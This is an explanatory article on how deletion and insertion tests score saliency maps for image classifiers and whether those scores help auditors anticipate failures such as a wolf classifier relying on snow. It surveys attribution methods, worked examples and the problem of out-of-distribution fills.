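# Deletion and insertion tests as checks on whether saliency maps help auditors predict model failures

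## Saliency maps, auditors and the argument that connects them

A saliency map, also called a heatmap or attribution map, is a picture that scores each part of an input by its importance to one output of a machine-learning model. On a photograph, the scores often appear as colours, with red over the parts that mattered most. Deletion and insertion tests grade these maps automatically. A program removes or restores parts of the input in the map's order of importance and records how the model's output changes. Researchers use the grades to compare methods of making maps. An auditor also needs a map to help predict where a model will fail, for example when a classifier mistakes snow for wolves.

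Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained this bad classifier on purpose. They picked 20 photographs in which every wolf stood against snow and no husky did, and fitted a logistic regression to features from an early layer of Google's Inception image network. On 60 further photographs, the classifier output "Wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the frame, and "Husky" otherwise. The animal's colour, position and pose made no difference. Such a classifier labels a wolf on snow correctly, but mislabels a husky on snow as "Wolf" and a wolf on grass as "Husky".

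Snow is a spurious cue here because it correlates with the label in the training data but not reliably when the model is in use. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann and colleagues (2024) formally define a correlation as spurious when it links the label to a feature that isn't relevant to solving the task as intended. A shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on that correlation. Whether a cue is spurious therefore depends partly on what people want from the model. Someone sorting photographs by habitat would count the snow as relevant and the animal as a distraction. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, such as waterbirds appearing in front of water more often than landbirds do. Others come from sampling, for instance when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature.

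Ordinary testing tends to miss a model's reliance on spurious correlations. Developers measure accuracy on held-back data, which often contains the same spurious correlations as the rest, as Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. Accuracy then stays high until the model runs on data without them. One of the paper's examples is a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to separate posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It scored 94% on held-back posts, where headers and author names gave away the answer, but 57.3%,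 close to chance, on websites about the two subjects.

An auditor here is anyone who inspects a model to find out where it will fail. The auditor wants to learn that the classifier relies on snow before it is given a picture of a husky on snow. Ideally, the saliency map for a correctly labelled wolf would highlight the snowy ground around the animal, and the auditor would conclude that the classifier is unreliable for any dog pictured on snow.

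### Where the numbers in a map come from

An attribution method is a procedure that produces saliency maps. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the result as a vector that distributes credit for one prediction among the features of the input, which for a photograph are pixels or patches. Dozens of methods exist, and they differ mainly in the comparison they use to define "importance".

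The oldest methods in common use take the gradient. If $S_c(I)$ is the score of class $c$ for image $I$, then $w = \partial S_c / \partial I$ is the rate at which the score would change with each colour value of each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, made a map by keeping the largest magnitude of $w$ across each pixel's colour values. Bright pixels are those where a small change would move the score a lot. Computing the map takes one backward pass through the network.

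Small changes are all that a gradient covers, though. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though $x$ is the only thing that could have raised the output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a reference input $x'$ (for photographs, typically a black image) and adds up the gradients along the straight line from there to the actual input:

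$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with 0 as the reference, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so its average is one half. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives $x$ an attribution of 1, which is the whole rise in the output. The attributions always add up to the change in output, $F(x) - F(x')$.

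Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, took gradients deeper inside the network instead. A convolutional network turns an image into stacks of small grids, or feature maps, each of which shows where in the picture some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM uses the last such stack. It weights each grid $A^k$ by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, $\alpha_k^c$, adds the weighted grids together and sets negative totals to zero:

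$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The map is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in the networks of the time, but it is specific to a class. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the map for each class covers the matching animal.

Saliency maps can also be made without gradients, by covering parts of the image. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. A patch was important if covering it lowered that probability. They wanted to know whether a classifier had located the object or was just using the surrounding context, which is the same question as in the wolf example. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) replaces the sliding square with many random masks $M$ and sets the importance of a pixel $\lambda$ to the average score over the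 masks that leave it visible, $\mathbb{E}[f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1]$. It needs no access to the model's internals. LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues, greys out random sets of patches and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, then uses its weights as the map.

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) place occlusion, RISE and LIME in a class of 26 methods that simulate removing features. They trace the idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which one removes a single factor, keeps the rest the same, and checks whether the effect disappears. Deletion and insertion tests, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced alongside RISE, apply the same reasoning to finished maps.

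Sarpong and Commey's central claim is that no method is free of assumptions. Changing the snow slightly, fading the photograph in from black and covering the snow with a grey square are different comparisons, so two correct computations on the same wolf photograph can produce different maps.

### Three tasks that go by the name of predicting failure

An auditor looking at a photograph and the model's output may want to judge whether that output is wrong, which Ribeiro and colleagues call trusting a prediction. Most people can tell a wolf from a husky without a saliency map, but they may be unable to check the label on a chest X-ray, and an odd-looking map might then serve as a warning. It would be a poor warning for the wolf classifier, because an accurate map marks the snow both when the model correctly labels a wolf on snow and when it mislabels a husky on snow.

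Predicting the model's output on a new image is a different task. Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's output on a given input, whether or not that output is correct. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) covers experiments that set people this task with images of huskies and wolves. In a variant called forward simulation, the person sees both the input and its explanation and has to say what the model decided. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes this as a way to test explanations. It gives the person somewhat more information than an auditor would have when forecasting, because anyone who can compute a saliency map for a new image has already run the model on it and can read the output. An auditor making a forecast has only the maps of earlier images, and must also know the new image's true label to predict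 whether the model will make an error.

An auditor may also look for a systematic flaw and try to describe a whole class of inputs, such as huskies on snow, on which the model fails. In Ribeiro and colleagues' terms, the auditor is then deciding whether to trust the model, and one map is seldom enough. Delzer and Bender describe Spectral Relevance Analysis, which clusters the maps of many images so that distinct decision strategies show up as distinct clusters. Selvaraju and colleagues likewise say that the purpose of explanations is to identify failure modes when models are still much weaker than people.

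An auditor who can do one task cannot necessarily do the next. Someone may notice that a particular husky has the wrong label without knowing why, and so won't anticipate the next such error. An auditor who has worked out the snow rule can predict the model's output for most photographs, but still cannot tell from a saliency map that highlights snow whether the animal in an unclear picture is a wolf.

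### Faithful maps and plausible maps

Faithfulness is how accurately a map reflects what the model's output depended on. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) define it more broadly, as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. They add that existing tests can contradict one another, so auditors have to choose among them. Plausibility is how far a map agrees with what a person would consider good evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg define it as how convincing an explanation is to people, and they stress in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) that an explanation can convince regardless of whether the model was right or the explanation is faithful.

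For the photograph of a wolf on snow, a map that marks the snow is faithful to the bad classifier, which relies on the snow, but implausible, because nobody would identify a wolf by the ground under it. A map of the same prediction that marks the ears and muzzle is plausible, because a zoologist would point to the same features, but unfaithful, because the output did not depend on them. The second map would be both plausible and faithful for a better classifier that does rely on the muzzle.

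A plausible but unfaithful map is dangerous for an auditor because it removes the reason to keep looking. Jacovi and Goldberg say this combination may be the worst case in the courtroom, where a judge may mistake an explanation of a reoffending forecast for the model's actual reasons. The implausible map highlighting snow is useful because it shows the auditor the kind of flaw an audit is meant to find. This is also why Petsiuk and colleagues objected to grading maps against human-drawn regions. A model may use grass to detect cows or the road to detect a car, and comparing its map with a human outline of the car penalizes a map that correctly highlights the road.

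A saliency map can also be useful without showing how the model reached its decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap over text that marks random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Readers would soon learn to distrust outputs where punctuation is marked, and they would perform better at their task.

### The argument in four steps

A case for handing an auditor the map with the best deletion or insertion score has to run something like this:

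1. A drop in output after removal shows that the removed region mattered.
2. A map that scores well therefore shows what the prediction rested on.
3. A person who sees the map takes from it the cue the model used.
4. Knowing that cue, the person can say on which other images the model will err.

The test involves no person. A person first appears in step 3, and step 4 is about photographs that nobody has tried on the model, rather than the one being viewed. Each step can fail even if the others hold.

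Suppose the score for "Wolf" collapses when a program paints the snow in a photo black. The model may have relied on the snow, or a wolf in front of a large black shape may be so unlike the training data that the score would have collapsed whatever the shape had replaced. In the second case, the drop would be no reason to believe the saliency map, even if the map were right about the snow and the auditor read it correctly.

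A region can also matter without being the only one the prediction depends on. For example, a classifier might respond to both snow and a dark line of trees. A map that ranked the snow first and the trees arbitrarily could still score well on a deletion test if removing the snow was enough to lower the output, and the auditor would not learn from the map that the classifier also relies on the trees.

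Interpreting the map also takes some guesswork. The hot patch at the bottom of the frame covers both snow and paws, so one auditor concludes that the classifier uses the snow and another that it uses the paws. "Snow" is not quite right either, since any light background there had the same effect. The map shows only where the cue is, and the auditor has to infer which property of that region the classifier uses. Some cues have no location. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", which no selection of patches could explain.

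An auditor who has correctly written down "light ground means Wolf" may still predict the model's errors badly. Each map concerns one photograph, and Ribeiro and colleagues caution that features that matter around one input may not matter to the model as a whole. A less crude classifier might rely on the snow in a wide shot and on the muzzle in a close-up. The auditor also needs to know something about future pictures, because the snow rule produces mistakes only when a picture shows snow without a wolf or a wolf without snow. The bad classifier would never be wrong in a reserve with wolves, no huskies and snow all year round.

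## How deletion and insertion tests turn a map into a score

In a deletion test, the output should fall quickly if the map ranks the parts of the image well. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, ran an early version on handwritten digits and called it pixel flipping.

The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that divides the model's output among the units of each earlier layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. Pixel values ran from −1 for white to 1 for black, so a program could reverse a pixel by changing its sign. The output for the correct digit fell sharply when the program flipped the highest-scored pixels first, but slowly when it started with pixels scored close to zero.

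Flipping the highest-ranked pixels of a 3 turned it into an 8. Some of those pixels lay in the blank space on the left, where an 8 would have strokes. That blank space was evidence for "3", so a map that marked it was correct. Bach and colleagues decided against grading maps by the outline of the digit because that would have counted these pixels as errors.

### From digits to photographs

A pixel in a colour photograph has no natural opposite. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, divided each photograph into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced the squares with random values, most relevant first. They reduced the resulting curve to one number, the area over the perturbation curve:

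$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \big( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \big) \Big\rangle$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the original image, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, $L$ is the number of replacements, and the angle brackets stand for an average over all images. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) describes the same quantity as the area between a flat curve at the original output and a falling curve below it. A larger area is better.

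Samek and colleagues replaced the first 100 squares, about 16% of each image, in 5,040 images from each of three datasets. Layer-wise relevance propagation scored best on all three. Gradient maps, which Simonyan and colleagues introduced, did worse than a random ordering on one dataset, whose photographs differed from the classifier's training images.

They also tried the score as a check on the network itself. While a network was learning to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10, the average score of its maps tracked its accuracy, even though computing the score requires no correct labels. They called this first evidence that heatmaps may help to assess a network's performance. An auditor could use the average score as a warning that a network is poorly trained, but couldn't use it to predict which images the network will get wrong, because it is an average over the whole dataset.

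### Searching for the smallest deletion

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, used deletion to produce the map. In what they call the deletion game, an optimizer looks for the smallest region whose removal makes the class score collapse. It adjusts a mask $m$ with a value for each pixel, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 removes it:

$$m^* = \arg\min_{m}\; \lambda \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 + f_c(\Phi(x_0; m))$$

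The first term is a charge for every removed pixel, at a price set by $\lambda$. The second is the score of class $c$ on the altered image $\Phi(x_0; m)$, in which a constant colour, random noise or blur takes the place of what the mask removes. The preservation game reverses the aim and looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high:

$$m^* = \arg\min_{m}\; \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 - f_c(\Phi(x_0; m))$$

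The deletion and preservation games can produce different maps for the same image. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that the deletion game generally marks fewer pixels, since destroying the evidence for a class takes fewer pixels than maintaining it. The paper also started from an image with no evidence for any class and used optimization to add pixels, which produced maps equivalent to those of the preservation game.

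Fong and Vedaldi also used deletion to check a rival method's map. That map highlighted the back bumper of a truck, which looks like reasonable evidence for a truck, but when they blurred a box over the bumper, the probability of "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850.

### The two RISE algorithms

Petsiuk and colleagues gave the tests their present names and form. Both procedures start from a finished map $S$, an image $I$, a model $f$ and a number $N$ of pixels to change at each step. The deletion score comes from this procedure:

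1. Run the model on the intact image and record the probability $h_0$ of the class that the map explains.
2. Set the $N$ highest-ranked pixels that remain to zero.
3. Run the model on the altered image and record the new probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every pixel is zero.
5. Plot the recorded probabilities against the fraction of pixels removed, and compute the area under the curve.

The insertion score uses the same ranking but builds the image up:

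1. Blur the whole image, run the model on the blurred copy and record the probability $h_0$.
2. Replace the $N$ highest-ranked pixels that are still blurred with the original ones.
3. Run the model again and record the new probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the copy is identical to the original.
5. Compute the area under the curve as before.

If the procedure takes $n$ steps and records $h_0, h_1, \dots, h_n$, the trapezoid rule, a standard way to compute such an area, gives

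$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{h_{i-1} + h_i}{2}$$

Both scores lie between 0 and 1. A good map has a low deletion score, because the probability drops early, and a high insertion score, because the probability rises early.

Deletion and insertion use different fills for practical reasons. If a program pastes pixels onto a plain canvas, the edge of the pasted region can affect the classifier's output. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval region that a classifier might label "balloon". A blurred canvas has fewer sharp edges, and it gave higher insertion scores for every method they tried. Blur works badly for deletion because a good classifier can often recover a small blurred region from its surroundings and the remaining coarse detail. They therefore used a constant value for deletion, although the choice of fill can also affect how far the output drops.

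Petsiuk and colleagues left people out of the test partly because human annotation is slow and expensive. They also argued, as they did against human-drawn regions, that an automatic test more fairly reflects how the classifier itself handles the problem. This is a good reason not to let people decide what the model relied on, but it doesn't show that people can use the map.

On the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, RISE had the best scores of the four methods in the comparison. These are the results for ResNet50, a widely used image classifier:

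| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.7267 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.6940 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.6766 |
| Sliding window | 0.1421 | 0.6618 |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and the ranking does not hold everywhere. In *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) tested a ResNet50 on photographs of birds. Grad-CAM++, a later variant of Grad-CAM, beat RISE on both deletion (0.0161 against 0.0279) and insertion (0.21 against 0.18).

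Scores for different models are also hard to compare. Petsiuk and colleagues wrote that the values were better for ResNet50 than for VGG16, an older and less accurate network, and attributed this to ResNet50 being the better classifier. Their insertion scores were better for ResNet50, but all four methods had lower, and so better, deletion scores on VGG16. This may be because VGG16 was less confident. If a model's probabilities were all half as large, both scores would be halved, so the same map would look better on deletion and worse on insertion.

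Gomez and colleagues correct for this by dividing each curve by its highest value before they take the area. Other details also vary. In *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers*, Yoshikawa and Iwata (2024) define each score as a plain average over the steps and note that some studies stop after the top 3.6%, 30% or 50% of pixels. Deletion scores of 0.10 in two papers may therefore measure different things.

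### A wolf in four patches

To see how the areas reward a correct ranking, suppose a photograph of a wolf has four patches of equal size, and each adds a fixed amount to the probability of "Wolf": 0.60 for the snow, 0.20 for the head, 0.10 for the body and 0 for the sky. The model gives "Wolf" a probability of 0.90 for the whole picture and 0 when every patch is removed.

One map ranks the patches in the order snow, head, body, sky. Another ranks them head, body, snow, sky, which is closer to how a person would recognize a wolf. The table shows the probability after each step.

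| Ranking and test | Start | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | 4 patches | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow first, deletion | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.2125 |
| Snow first, insertion | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.6875 |
| Head first, deletion | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.4375 |
| Head first, insertion | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.4625 |

The trapezoid rule gives the first and last values half weight, so the deletion area for the snow-first ranking is $(0.45 + 0.30 + 0.10 + 0 + 0)/4$. The less plausible map scores better on both tests, which is the correct result because this model relies mostly on snow.

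In this example, swapping two neighbouring patches in the ranking changes each area by a quarter of the difference between their contributions. Confusing the snow with the head worsens each area by 0.10, but confusing the head with the body worsens it by only 0.025. A map can therefore score close to the best possible while ranking the minor cues wrongly, and an auditor may need those cues to understand the model's behaviour on pictures without snow.

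For each ranking, the two areas add up to 0.90, so a map that improves on one test must improve equally on the other. This holds only because the patches' effects on the score add and both tests use the same empty picture. Real networks regularly depart from this pattern. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) reports that blurring its saliency maps improved their insertion scores but worsened their deletion scores.

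*Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split for segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel. Sakib and colleagues tested only the top 20% of pixels within the target object. A method that masks regions directly did best on deletion, and a gradient method with broader maps did best on insertion. The researchers therefore decided not to rank methods by insertion alone.

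### Only the order counts

Both algorithms use the map only to decide which pixels to delete or insert next, so the scores ignore how much the pixels' values differ. Gomez and colleagues showed this by rescaling the values of one saliency map to make the highlighted area more and more concentrated, without changing the order of the pixels. The four maps they display range from a broad glow to a small bright spot but have identical deletion and insertion scores.

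For the wolf, too, one map might give the snow 0.97, the head 0.02, the body 0.01 and the sky 0, while another might give them 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22. Both maps get the best possible scores because both rank the patches correctly, but either could mislead an auditor about the snow, which supplies two thirds of the probability. An auditor who saw the first map would probably conclude that nothing else mattered, and would be surprised when the model responded to a wolf's head on grass. The second map would suggest that the model uses all four patches about equally, so the auditor might not suspect the snow.

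Gomez and colleagues proposed more measures to cover this gap. Their sparsity measure rescales the map to run from 0 to 1 and divides the maximum by the mean, which gives about 3.9 for the concentrated wolf map and 2 for the even one. Another measure, deletion correlation, compares each region's value in the map with the drop in the model's output from removing that region. On the bird photographs, RISE reached a correlation of 0.57, and the other attribution methods tested on the ResNet50 ranged from 0.31 to 0.36. The insertion correlation was close to zero or slightly negative for all of them. The brightness of a region in these maps was therefore a poor guide to how much the region mattered. Gomez and colleagues leave it to user studies to test whether people do better with sparse or well-calibrated maps.

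### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness in text

Researchers who work on text use a close relative of these tests. DeYoung and colleagues defined two measures for a rationale, meaning the set of words that an explanation picks out as the reason for a prediction. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability when a program removes the rationale and keeps the other words. Sufficiency is the drop when it keeps the rationale and removes everything else. If $x$ is the full text, $r$ the rationale and $f_c$ the probability of the predicted class,

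$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f_c(x) - f_c(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f_c(x) - f_c(r)$$

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because the model doesn't make the same prediction without it, and low sufficiency, because the model still makes that prediction from the rationale alone. The name "sufficiency" is slightly confusing, since a lower score means the words are closer to being sufficient.

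The measures work for any set of parts, including parts of the wolf picture. If the rationale is the snow patch, comprehensiveness is $0.90 - 0.30 = 0.60$ and sufficiency is $0.90 - 0.60 = 0.30$. If the rationale is the head and body, comprehensiveness is 0.30 and sufficiency is 0.60. Comprehensiveness corresponds to one point on the deletion curve, and sufficiency to one point on the insertion curve. To grade a full ranking of words, one can compute both measures at several cut-offs, such as the top 10% and the top 20%, and average each measure across them.

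### Training on the score

Because a program can compute deletion and insertion scores, researchers can also optimize them. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* chose the network layers for its method according to the gap between the two scores. Yoshikawa and Iwata fine-tuned the classifier itself. A pixel is either among the top-ranked ones or not, which gives an optimizer no gradient, so they made the selection gradual and added both scores to the classifier's training objective. Methods such as LIME and Grad-CAM got better scores on the fine-tuned classifiers, which kept their high accuracy. The improved maps describe the fine-tuned classifier, so they give an auditor no more information about the original one.

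Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network to draw maps that score well. They say that, to their knowledge, no earlier attribution method optimized the insertion or deletion curve directly. Because the insertion area is an average over all possible cut-offs, their method, Ra-NEM, can pick a few cut-offs $k$ at random for each training image instead of computing the whole curve. For each cut-off, it keeps the $k$ highest-ranked pixels, fills the rest with zeros, blur or noise, and runs the classifier. It then adjusts the map-drawing network to raise the probability of the class the classifier originally predicted. To make this adjustment possible, the method adds random noise to the ranking and uses a smooth approximation of the hard cut-off.

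Møller and colleagues also state that the two areas are mirror images whenever the fill is the same, $\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{ins}} = 1 - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{del}}$. Whether that is right depends on what deletion means. Their equation (3) defines the deletion curve for an input with $d$ features as

$$c_{\text{del}}(i) = 1 - \delta\big(x,\ \omega(x, \{\text{top } d - i \text{ features}\})\big)$$

where $\omega$ keeps the listed features and fills the others, and $\delta$ is the probability of the original class on the result. At $i = 1$ only the lowest-ranked feature is missing. This curve therefore removes the least important features first and records how much probability is lost, which makes it the insertion curve read backwards and subtracted from 1. For the snow-first ranking of the wolf picture, its area by the trapezoid rule is 0.3125, which is indeed $1 - 0.6875$. The standard deletion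 test removes the snow first and gives 0.2125. The identity is correct for the definition in equation (3), but it doesn't apply to the test that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced.

The difference affects what Ra-NEM learns, because its training always keeps the top-ranked pixels and fills in the others. It never removes the top-ranked pixels to measure how the classifier responds to the rest, as the standard deletion test does. If a classifier can fall back on a second cue, a map could do very well in this training and still rank that cue very low.

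Møller and colleagues compared Ra-NEM with eight other methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers. They measured faithfulness as the insertion area minus the deletion area, so a higher score is better.

| Classifier | Ra-NEM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | RISE, 0.568 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | NEMt, 0.440 |
| ViT | 0.506 | Integrated Gradients, 0.456 |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | RISE, 0.532 |

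NEMt is an earlier method from the same family that marks a set of important pixels without ranking them. Ra-NEM had the highest average score across the classifiers, 0.494, against 0.422 for RISE. It was also about 3,000 times as fast as RISE, because its trained network produces a map in one pass. Its lead is less clear on individual classifiers. Ra-NEM ranked fifth on VGG16, and Møller and colleagues do not report its advantage over RISE on ResNet50 or over Integrated Gradients on ViT as statistically significant. They suggest that it sometimes highlights the wrong area because it predicts a map for each new image without checking it against the classifier's output.

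Ra-NEM also did well on a related measure, the share of the image that must be removed before the predicted class changes. On ResNet50, this was 16.8% for Ra-NEM and 24.2% for RISE. The result is useful support because Ra-NEM was not trained on that exact measure, but the measure is still a removal test and relies on the same kind of altered image.

This training does not reward a map for being easy to read. Møller and colleagues point out that Ra-NEM's values only rank the pixels and do not reflect how much the output would fall without them, so an auditor cannot assume that a region that looks twice as bright is twice as important. They also note that Integrated Gradients, the runner-up on ViT, produced maps there that were of limited use to end users despite high faithfulness scores.

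## Removed evidence or an unfamiliar image: what a drop in output shows

When a deletion test paints the snow black, the probability of "Wolf" falls from 0.90 to 0.30. The missing snow or the unfamiliar black shape may have caused the drop, and the deletion curve shows only their combined effect. Researchers call an input unlike the training data out-of-distribution, and a model's output on it may be arbitrary.

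Separating the two effects would take a third picture, $x^*$, with the same wolf in a natural scene without snow. If $x$ is the original and $x'$ the blackened version, then

$$f(x) - f(x') = \underbrace{\big(f(x) - f(x^*)\big)}_{\text{missing evidence}} + \underbrace{\big(f(x^*) - f(x')\big)}_{\text{effect of the fill}}$$

If the classifier would give the wolf on grass a probability of 0.35, the missing snow accounts for 0.55 of the 0.60 drop. If it would give 0.85, the snow accounts for only 0.05 and the black shape for the rest. The deletion score is the same in both cases, but only the first gives an auditor reason to worry about huskies on snow. There is also no single correct $x^*$, since grass, sand and a carpet might all give different probabilities.

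A fill can raise an output as well as lower it. In the balloon example from Petsiuk and colleagues, any map that first restored an oval region to the plain canvas could get a high insertion score for "balloon", even if the pixels inside the oval did not contribute to the original prediction.

Deletion scores can also depend on how scattered the removed pixels are. When they made RISE maps, Petsiuk and colleagues avoided masking pixels independently, because slight changes to pixel values can swing a classifier's confidence. But the deletion test removes the pixels the map ranks highest, however scattered they are, so a speckled map produces a speckled image. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls this pixel isolation. Based on a comparison with random masking, it concludes that isolated pixels and lost information both contribute to the falling curve.

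### How much of a drop can come from the fill

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) reports that a ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet test images correctly. When the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks of the same design on images altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore held enough information to classify most of the images, and the original network failed largely because it had not been trained on images like these.

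A deletion test produces images this damaged before the image is empty. The experiment provides less evidence about the first few steps, when most of the photograph is still intact.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that the usual objection is badly put. For a given trained model, the output clearly fell because someone replaced part of the input. Asking what the model would have done if the altered input had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

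Hase and colleagues object that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data, but the output on an unfamiliar input also depends on the random starting weights and on settings that the developers chose for other reasons. They give the example of a language model that learns to label single words as positive or negative. If the test replaces the word with a special mask token, that token is the whole input, so the test compares the model's output for every word with its output for that one token. The token never appeared in the sentiment training data, so the data cannot have taught the model what to output for it.

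This version of the objection is more relevant to the auditor's problem. If the output changes when a deletion test replaces the snow with black, the replacement did cause the change. But the auditor needs to know whether the classifier learned to treat snow as evidence for a wolf, because future photographs will contain snow but no black shapes.

### Different fills, different winners

If the fill had little effect, changing it would leave the ranking of attribution methods alone. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, checked this on a ResNet50 with more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They used 11 fills:

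- three fixed colours: zero, the dataset's average colour and its median colour
- a random colour, and the average colour of the photograph itself
- two kinds of random noise
- the image's own pixels, shuffled across the whole picture or within a small area
- two versions of the image with part of its frequency spectrum scrambled

The deletion ranking changed markedly with the fill. A researcher could therefore choose a fill that favours one method, deliberately or not.

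Insertion rankings were much steadier across fills, but Picard and colleagues think this steadiness comes from a bias in the test. They measured how unfamiliar each altered image was by comparing the network's internal representation of it with its nearest neighbour among familiar images. On average, about 80% of the insertion area came from strongly out-of-distribution images. Every insertion run starts from an image that is all fill, so the test favours maps that produce a familiar image in as few steps as possible. The rankings could agree across fills because they share this bias.

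For deletion the pattern was reversed, and most of the area under the curve came from images close to the training data. This is partly because the probability is high while the picture is nearly intact, so those early steps account for most of the area under a falling curve. The drop itself may still have happened on an unfamiliar image.

The results were no better on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Across nine fills and 6,000 maps, deletion rankings were as unreliable as on the ResNet50, and insertion rankings depended more on the fill.

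A good fill should remove the information in a region without making the picture strange. None of the standard fills did both. Picard and colleagues measured removal by how far the network's raw class scores fell, and found that the fills that removed more information also pushed images further from the training distribution. When they gave the network pictures made only of fill, it assigned classes to most of them with high confidence. Even a plain grey square that looks blank to a person may therefore act as evidence for some class.

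They therefore designed a fill for each model. It starts from the typical strengths $r$ of the frequencies in the dataset's images. An optimizer then adjusts only the phases $\varphi$, which determine how the frequencies line up, to bring the activations in the network's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \big\lVert f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big) \big\rVert_2^2$$

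Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the frequencies back into an image, and $f_\ell$ is the network up to layer $\ell$. If the optimizer succeeds, the final layer receives no information about any class. The resulting fill removed more information than standard fills that made the image equally unfamiliar.

Making this fill, however, requires access to the model's internals, which an outside auditor may lack, and the optimizer may not find the best solution. The fills that Picard and colleagues made for nine models also varied greatly, so an auditor comparing two models would have to use a different fill for each. And a better compromise between two desirable properties doesn't show that the resulting ranking is correct.

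### No neutral fill, even for a linear model

Picard and colleagues also looked for the same instability in a simple linear model, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, which multiplies each feature $x_i$ by a fixed weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. In this model, several attribution methods produce one of two rankings. Saliency, their name for the plain gradient map, ranks features by $w_i$, as does SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Gradient-Input multiplies the gradient by the feature's value and so ranks features by $w_i x_i$, as do Integrated Gradients with a zero reference, RISE and occlusion.

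Their first proposition is that Gradient-Input, Integrated Gradients, RISE and occlusion get the best possible deletion score when the fill is zero. Setting feature $i$ to zero lowers the output by $w_i x_i$, so the output falls fastest when features are removed in descending order of $w_i x_i$.

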